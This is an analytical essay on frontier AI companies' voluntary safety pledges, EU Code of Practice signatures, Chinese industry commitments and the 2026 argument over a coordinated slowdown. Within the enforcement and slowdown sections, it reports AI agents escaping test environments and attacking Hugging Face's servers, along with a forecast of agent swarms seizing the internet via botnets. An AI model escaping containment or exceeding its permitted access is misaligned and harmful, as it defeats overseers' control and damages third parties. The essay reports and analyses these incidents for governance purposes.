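| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
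| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

An earlier version of METR's list, from after Nvidia joined, has eleven frameworks. Nvidia's is missing and xAI's is only a draft, so roughly half of the twenty signatories met the deadline. The total was twelve by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and still twelve when METR updated that report in December. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. Companies that missed the deadline by a few weeks did publish frameworks, but the rest seem to have abandoned the pledge.

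A published framework may also fall short of what the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen first signatories nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Those ten included Meta and xAI, which METR lists as having published frameworks. METR records whether a framework exists, while the Midas Project also assessed the frameworks' quality and found the risk thresholds vague in all of them. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. These grades are one small group's opinion, but the complaint about vague thresholds matters because the promise not to deploy a dangerous model depends on those thresholds.

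### Two disputes about what a pledge required

Meta said it had fulfilled the 2023 commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed, because they counted that material as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared unpublished information. Meta still earned three of the four information-sharing points in other ways, such as through its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. It missed the point for sharing with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

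Meta's argument is reasonable, since the commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" and officials can read a public document. But the pact has a separate commitment on public reporting, so under Meta's reading the information-sharing commitment would add little. The information was also supposed to cover attempts to get around safeguards, and publishing the details of a successful attempt would help future attackers. Wang and colleagues have the better reading, and I think most people would agree, but a company that read the text Meta's way would not have been acting dishonestly.

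The other dispute concerns access to models before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, and it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", without addressing the missing access.

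Whether the three companies broke their pledge depends on what they agreed to. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the Bletchley pledge differently, as a promise by eight companies to "deepen" access to future models before release. A company could deepen access a little and still withhold the model that testers most wanted to see. But if Politico was right, the three companies had given no pre-release access after five months, which is hard to reconcile with either version of the pledge.

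### Do pledges improve conduct, or do careful companies sign them?

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had an average score of 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The gap alone doesn't show that signing a pledge, or having signed it earlier, makes a company behave better.

The scores can't show whether signing made companies more careful, because all sixteen companies signed and there are no non-signatories to compare them with. The July signatories had only two months more than the later group, and both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already suited the commitments better. This is a selection problem, because if careful companies are more willing to sign, signatories will look careful even if signing changes nothing.

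The details suggest that the July signatories scored higher because of which companies they were, rather than because they signed earlier. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six took the top six places, with an average of 74%. The seventh, Inflection, signed on the same day and scored 37%, below the September average. The early signatories' lead therefore comes entirely from six large developers, which also have more staff to write the documents that earn points.

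Some points can't be due to the pledge. The researchers searched for what companies had done since the start of 2023, six months before anyone signed. Adobe earned a point for founding the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019.

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison between signatories of the Seoul commitments and two companies that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On a scale where an A is worth 4, the seven signatories in the index average about 1.4 and the two non-signatories about 0.7. Without Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the remaining signatories (Z.ai, xAI and Mistral) average 0.6, slightly below the non-signatories. Mistral scored lowest of all nine companies. The sample is too small to prove much, and the index includes signing the Seoul commitments among its indicators, which favours signatories.

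Timing is better evidence that a pledge had an effect. The 2024 edition of METR's report compared the frameworks of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline, twelve companies had frameworks. Nvidia signed in February and published one within weeks. Some of these companies might have published anyway, as customers and regulators took more interest in AI risk, but that wouldn't easily explain why so many did so around the same date. The Seoul pledge probably led several companies to write and publish frameworks that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. The timing doesn't show whether the frameworks then changed how the companies built and released models.

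### Whether companies follow their own frameworks

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The institute says the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

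xAI shows why this matters for the Seoul pledge. It published a framework, so it appears on METR's list as having done what it promised. But according to the institute, xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. The central promise at Seoul was to hold a model back when its risks passed a threshold, and a framework without that connection leaves the promise out. xAI could follow its own document perfectly and release the model anyway.

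The better-graded companies have milder versions of the same problem. At OpenAI, leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it's unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The institute also found that all four top companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

There is less evidence on whether the companies do what their frameworks require. According to the index, Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still doing so. But Anthropic's rating is based on its own answers to the institute's survey, so it is closer to a claim of compliance than an independent check. The institute also isn't a neutral grader, because it gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a company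 could decline both and still be careful with its models.

The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May 2026, and Anthropic has since issued another. Frequent revision may well suggest that Anthropic uses the policy, since people rarely update a document they ignore. But it also means that anyone who accuses Anthropic of a breach has to say which version was in force at the time.

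Outside investigators can avoid some of these problems, but only if the developer agrees to give them access. METR's *Featured Research* lists a May 2026 report on frontier risks, independent reviews of developers' own risk assessments, and an August investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. Its findings are much better evidence than a company's website, because investigators can compare what a developer wrote with what its systems did.

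In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest. He alone assigned the ratings, and he offers the patterns he finds as hypotheses. Drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, he says accountability requires that outsiders can observe what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it justify itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI, because it reviews them before sale, can question the manufacturer, and can order a recall.

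The groups that track AI pledges meet part of the first condition. They can't make a company answer questions, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey. The worst penalty they can impose is a bad grade. Mistral got an F in July 2026, when it still had no published framework, and signed the Paris Declaration that November.

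## Why some companies refuse to sign

Mistral signed in Paris with its Seoul promise still unkept, so a signature can evidently cost a company very little. That makes the companies that stay out harder to understand, especially when they already do much of what a pact asks. A company might stay out on any of these grounds:

- It objects to the content, because it thinks the text demands too much or the wrong things.
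- It fears legal consequences, because a regulator or a court might use the signature against it.
- It objects to the convener, meaning the government or other body that runs the pact.
- It prefers another forum, where it has already made similar promises or would rather make them.

Companies often give no reason for refusing, so outsiders have to infer one from their other actions. Suppose a developer stays out of a pact on outside testing. If it objects to the testing, it should also reject testing in pacts with other hosts, and it might sign this one if it could leave that clause out. If it is worried about the law, it may well hire outside testers anyway, and it should be most reluctant to sign when the host can fine it. If it objects to the host, it should be willing to sign nearly the same text with a different host.

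A developer that refuses one pact but signs another may prefer the other forum or dislike the first pact's host, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. Dates help a bit, since a company that has already made a promise in one forum has less reason to repeat it in another. It also helps to know whether the company works with the host on other things. Some companies never received an invitation, so they didn't refuse.

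### What signing the EU Code changes

The EU's Code of Practice is the best case to study because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it by sending in a form, so a company can't be missing because it wasn't invited. Meta also refused publicly and gave reasons.

The Code has three chapters, each tied to duties in the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the transparency chapter, a developer documents its model on a standard form, and under the copyright chapter, it adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers all providers of general-purpose models.

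The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that these developers must address, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) quotes measures in which signatories agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the company.

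Signing changes only how a company proves that it has met these duties. The Commission will mainly check whether a signatory follows the Code. A developer that hasn't signed, even one with identical safety procedures, has to report its measures and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies outside the Code may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

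Signatories may also withdraw at any time, and the Code is a stopgap until European technical standards take effect, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

### Meta's reasons

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, eight days after the European Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also said the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

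Kaplan's claim about scope is plausible. The Act requires the most advanced developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code turns these general duties into specific measures. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a company can reduce a risk without assigning responsibility for it at every level. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an "adequate" tool for showing compliance, but this doesn't refute Kaplan, because it means that following the Code is enough to comply, not that every measure in it is required.

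His claim about uncertainty is weaker. The Commission says signing gives companies more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance, and it seems to be right. A signatory knows what the regulator will look at, while a company outside the Code has to design its own proof and wait to see whether the regulator accepts it. The Commission also promised to be patient with signatories that needed time to put all the measures in place. Refusing does give Meta more freedom, including to argue about what the Act itself requires, but it doesn't give Meta more certainty.

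Refusing to sign may give Meta less freedom than it hoped. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, expected developers to have signed the Code by August 2026 or complied "with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers before the office, so this is his interpretation and not official policy. If he's right, the office measures all developers against the Code, whether or not they sign it. That would support Kaplan's complaint that a voluntary text goes further than the law, but it would also mean that Meta gains little by not signing.

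Kaplan said Meta refused the Code because of its content and the legal risk. Meta's conduct fits the legal risk explanation somewhat better. It published version 1.1 of its own safety framework on 14 July 2025, four days before refusing the Code, so it had no objection to putting risk limits in writing. It also signed the Seoul commitments and the Accord, and nobody can fine a company for breaking either. But Kaplan opened his statement by saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", which sounds like an objection to the host. The Commission both convened the Code and enforces the Act, so the EU case can't distinguish an objection to the host from a concern about legal risk. The host in Paris was also European, but the text there carried no fines, so Meta's absence is slight evidence that the host matters.

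Meta's reasons for refusing to sign may become clearer when European standards replace the Code. If the standards contain much the same measures and Meta adopts them without opposing them, it probably objected to signing a promise to the Commission. If Meta opposes the standards too, it probably did object to the Code's content, as it said.

### xAI's partial signature and the companies that signed

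xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that the Act and the Code had a portion that promotes AI safety, but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI therefore has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected others with the same host and regulator, which is strong evidence that it objected to their content. If Meta had objected only to the rules on copyright or documentation, it could also have signed just the safety chapter. Meta either disliked something in that chapter as well or didn't want to sign anything.

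The chapter xAI accepted commits it to base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, but almost a year later the Future of Life Institute found no such link between risk and release decisions at the company.

Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral and other European companies had asked the EU to delay the whole Act for two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed anyway. OpenAI described the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region. Anthropic had not stated a position when Meta refused, but it was among the first signatories two weeks later. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign and that he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

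Dislike of the law doesn't predict refusal very well. Google and Mistral both had complaints but signed, apparently because they decided it was the easier way to comply with a law they had to obey anyway. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission did apply pressure by promising extra questions to companies that stayed out, but "forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused to sign and xAI rejected two of the three chapters.

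The number of signatories has since fallen. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 at the start of August 2025. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21, plus xAI. It's unclear whether the others withdrew, merged or left the list for another reason.

### What has followed since enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August.

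Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they include Chinese companies.

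The Commission's tone then hardened because AI agents had broken out of test environments. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

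In October the Commission confirmed that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the Code. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This broad reading could trigger the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

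Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, then disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO published her remarks in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) on 9 November, the day both companies signed the Paris Declaration.

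Signing the Code evidently doesn't protect a company from questions once its agents have broken into someone else's servers, but that doesn't show that Meta was wise to stay out. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best-known incidents, so they would probably have faced questions whether or not they had signed, and Meta may have received just as many in private. The Commission promised signatories fewer requests, but outsiders can't check this while it keeps the recipients secret. It hasn't announced a finding of breach against OpenAI or Anthropic, and the fear that a signature will count against a company in a legal dispute is still untested.

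### The Chinese industry's own commitments

Most Chinese developers have not signed Western-led pacts, but many have made similar promises at home. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

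The companies promised to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and research the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares these commitments with the Seoul commitments and finds the wording so close in places that Seoul was probably the model.

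He also finds two differences between the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, levels of risk that a company promises not to cross, while the Chinese companies promised only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese text also has a line on open releases, under which signatories "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". It doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could publish its weights with a short warning and claim to have complied. But the clause treats open release as a normal practice that requires care, which suits developers like DeepSeek.

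Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul in May 2024, although the organisers had approached several. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the domestic text but never the Seoul one, and a preference for another forum explains this fairly well. Singer argues that governance ideas gain legitimacy in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The alliance also works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and its earlier recommendations contributed to Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Chinese companies therefore have good reason to sign the domestic text and may find it hard to refuse.

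An objection to red lines could also explain DeepSeek's and Alibaba's absence. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments despite the red lines, but their promised frameworks are still missing, so their signatures are weak evidence that they accept the content. A domestic pact with real thresholds would be a better test. In July 2025, a network of Chinese AI institutions moved the alliance's text slightly in that direction by reissuing it with new language on the misuse of frontier systems and on international cooperation. The version Secrss published keeps the open-source clause and still contains no thresholds.

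Little is known about compliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It also treated DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 round as a warning sign, but the July 2025 text was issued in the name of the network's members and lists no companies, so the absence may mean nothing. Sources also conflict on Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that the company had published a framework and was still implementing it, but the institute's 2026 index found no published framework.

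The best evidence that the commitments are more than public relations is that CAICT, the state-backed research academy leading the work on them, has publicly rated named companies' models as high risk. In July 2025 it released results for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT says it will follow up on the commitments with disclosure and testing. But most of its other results leave out the names, and the tests measure how models behave, not whether a company has a safety team or tested the model before release.

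CAICT also tests for somewhat different dangers. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks. CAICT began to close that gap in February 2026, when it added frontier risks to its benchmark. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), industry insiders in China say that outsiders shouldn't judge their companies by Western standards. That argument is fair for politically sensitive content, but less convincing for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the harm would be much the same in any country.

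### Whether open-weight developers refuse and closed laboratories sign

The table shows whether twelve companies fit the common assumption that closed laboratories sign safety pacts and open-weight developers refuse. Entries for the EU Code are based on the Commission's September 2026 list. "Absent" means only that the company's name is missing. "Not invited" is an inference from reports of the White House lunch, which don't mention the companies marked this way among the guests.

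| Company | Model releases | Seoul | EU Code | Accord | Paris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Closed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Mostly closed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| xAI | Mostly closed | Signed | Partly signed | Signed | Absent |
| Amazon | Mostly closed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Absent |
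| Microsoft | Mixed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Signed |
| Meta | Mixed | Signed | Absent (refused) | Signed | Absent |
| Mistral | Mostly open | Signed | Signed | Not invited | Signed |
| Nvidia | Mostly open | Signed | Absent | Signed | Absent |
| Z.ai | Mostly open | Signed | Absent | Not invited | Absent |
| DeepSeek | Mostly open | Absent | Absent | Not invited | Absent |
| Alibaba | Mostly open | Absent | Absent | Not invited | Absent |

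Mostly open developers appear less likely to sign. The five closed or mostly closed developers gave 15 full signatures and one partial one out of a possible 20. The five mostly open developers gave 6 out of a possible 16, a total that excludes one pact for the four of them that probably had no chance to sign it.

Most of that gap comes from the three Chinese companies. Without them, the open developers signed 5 times out of 7, which is close to the closed developers' rate. Counting Meta as an open developer makes the rate 7 out of 11. The sample is tiny, but a company's country seems to matter more than whether it releases its weights.

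The assumption fits the EU Code better when that pact is considered alone. All five closed developers signed at least part of it, while Mistral was the only open developer in the table to sign. This may be partly because the Act exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork, so their developers have less compliance to prove and gain less from signing. But Arab48 notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models can't use it as a reason not to sign.

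Location also matters. Some smaller European companies that publish model weights, such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias, have signed the Code, while the American and Chinese open developers in the table have not. The European companies may care more about their standing with a regulator in their home market, or they may find it easy to sign when the safety chapter doesn't apply to their models. Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments and the Accord but not the Code, and it's unclear why.

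## Whether a collective slowdown protects the leading companies

None of the four pacts in that table limits how fast a company may improve its models. In 2026, employees and executives of the leading laboratories began asking for such limits. Smaller developers, antitrust officials and some customers replied that a shared slowdown would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

### What the two proposals ask for

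The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no tools exist for slowing all the companies together.

The letter's signers agree that there should be a way to slow AI development, but disagree about when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. Amodei signed the same letter but opposes a pause. The signers also differ on who should go first. Schulman thinks the laboratories should start, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic thinks a great deal depends on American support, including the liberties of the free world. The letter probably attracted so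 many signers partly because it leaves these questions open.

Amodei's own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, is more definite. He says companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, for two reasons. The first is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks progress has become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is his own judgement, and much of the essay's urgency depends on it.

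He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
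3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, so even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

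The second step matters most for competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what it might involve. Companies could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer went further. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI.

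At the end of November, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". When he announced the essay, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement while attacking his motives.

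### How other executives responded

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all said they agreed on the day the first essay appeared. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI and said his company had been discussing pacing for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

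With his addition, Musk takes back much of his endorsement. Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement largely concerns what happens inside a laboratory before any release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased model. A company that delayed its products but kept its research at full speed would solve neither problem. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right that neither reply fully endorses the plan.

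NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that Nadella also says he supports slowing down, but that the executives don't agree on how to do it. Zuckerberg thinks each laboratory should set its own pace, which leaves room for Meta to slow down by itself but rules out Amodei's second step. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' letter in July, so people within one company can also disagree.

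The executives have mostly endorsed a slower pace without saying how much slower. Altman's promise on evaluators is the part outsiders can check. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls it an excellent commitment but reports that the laboratories are not giving evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. If that's right, even the easiest of the three steps has proved harder than its supporters expected.

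### The incumbency argument

Critics of the slowdown say it would protect incumbents, the companies that already lead the market. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A collective slowdown freezes the ranking of AI companies.
2. A frozen ranking favours the leaders.
3. The leaders know this.
4. So their safety case for a slowdown is suspect.

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, stated the first two premises most clearly. The United Arab Emirates backs the institute, which develops open-source AI tools. Bellamy told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a freeze would make that gap permanent.

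Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a blanket slowdown arranged in private "would lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most computing power, money and distribution. Cohere has accepted other safety pacts, signing the White House and Seoul commitments and publishing the framework it had promised. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

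All three companies compete with the laboratories they criticise, so their interests are as obvious as Anthropic's. Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, does not represent an AI developer. He told NPR that when powerful companies lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer win customers with a better product and must either sell themselves to an incumbent or close. His point also applies to fundraising, because a startup may need to promise investors that it will overtake a competitor, and a freeze would prevent it from making that promise.

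### Whether a slowdown would freeze the ranking

Whether the first premise is true depends on who has to slow down. Suppose every developer normally advances one step a month and a follower is six steps behind the leader, which is roughly where Bellamy places his institute.

| Who slows down | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Both stop | 6 steps | 6 steps |
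| Both go at half speed | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Only the leader goes at half speed | 3 steps | None |
| Only the leader stops | None | None, if the follower then stops too |

Bellamy's and Frosst's objections fit the second and third rows. At half speed the gap stays constant, but the follower is worse off because it needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. In the last two rows the slowdown helps the follower, so the premise that it protects the leader is false.

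Amodei's first essay doesn't make clear which kind of slowdown he means. A limit on the rate of progress that applied equally to every frontier developer would preserve their ranking. A checkpoint at a set capability level would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. A limit on recursive self-improvement would probably slow the leaders most, because they have the best models for automating their research.

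A related Anthropic proposal would exempt smaller developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal, a framework for binding regulation that the company published in June 2026. Its testing and disclosure rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations of computation and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer with revenue of $200 million and a research budget of $400 million would be exempt, however large its model. Lawfare notes that Amodei has long said rules should spare companies that are not at the frontier. A slowdown with similar thresholds would look more like the last two rows of the table than the middle ones.

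Followers might still lose for three reasons. The first is that their exemption ends when they catch up. A checkpoint lets a follower catch up with the leader, but the follower can't move ahead until it has passed the same tests. Anthropic also wants the thresholds to depend eventually on a model's capabilities, which would bring in smaller companies that build powerful models cheaply.

Followers also learn from leaders. Amodei concedes in his second essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so when the leaders slow down, their imitators may slow down too. The follower in the table might then advance less than one step a month, even if no rule applied to it.

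The last reason is that a company can lead in ways other than having the best model. If a slowdown limited training, OpenAI and Anthropic could still buy chips and sign up customers, which is why Frosst mentions computing power, capital and distribution. Outside evaluation also costs money. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, puts Anthropic's contract with the consultancy Accenture at $1 billion over five years. If the figure is right, a contract that size would take 40% of the annual revenue of a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, although a smaller company could presumably hire a cheaper evaluator.

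A slowdown that binds only the most capable models would probably narrow the capability gap between the leading companies and their competitors, while a uniform slowdown would preserve it. Neither would do much to reduce the leaders' advantages in money and customers.

The second premise is also less certain than it sounds. If development stopped, the leader would keep its position but lose the next model, the main thing it could charge more for. Rivals could use the time to make their products cheaper, and developers outside the agreement, including those that release open weights, could keep improving. The leaders' investors have also paid for growth. Hot Air puts Anthropic's valuation at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public, which would be hard to justify if its models stopped getting better. A leader therefore has commercial reasons both for and against a slowdown.

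### What a commercial motive proves

The leaders know that a slowdown could suit them. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is strong evidence for the critics' third premise. But no laboratory would join a slowdown that it expected to ruin it, so Amodei would have good reason to write this whether he was mainly worried about safety or about market share.

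The conclusion is about motive and doesn't refute the claim about risk. A company that makes fire doors will lobby for laws that require them, but fires are still dangerous. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, regardless of what Amodei hopes to gain from that fact, and the evidence comes from METR's investigation, OpenAI and Hugging Face as well as from Anthropic.

Amodei's commercial motive matters for claims that depend on his word, such as his forecast of an internet-wide botnet within a year. That forecast is less credible than the same one from someone with nothing to sell. Motive matters even more for the design of the remedy, because a company could be honest about a risk and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the solution that hurts its business least.

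People can believe that AI poses a grave risk without supporting the slowdown. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in a consumer lawsuit against it, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the big companies control its safety. He accepts a risk as grave as any in Amodei's essay but rejects the agreement. Mowshowitz also accepts the risk, and he criticizes Anthropic's precautions as far too weak.

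Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the most cynical view, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would not give its rivals six weeks or more without getting anything in return. But the sacrifice is small, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway for engineering reasons.

This suspicion predates these proposals. In 2023 the venture capitalist Martin Casado, the computer scientist Andrew Ng and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, warned that AI regulation could entrench the biggest companies. Ng accused large technology companies of encouraging fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. All three had interests of their own, since Tan and Casado invest in startups and Ng has founded several.

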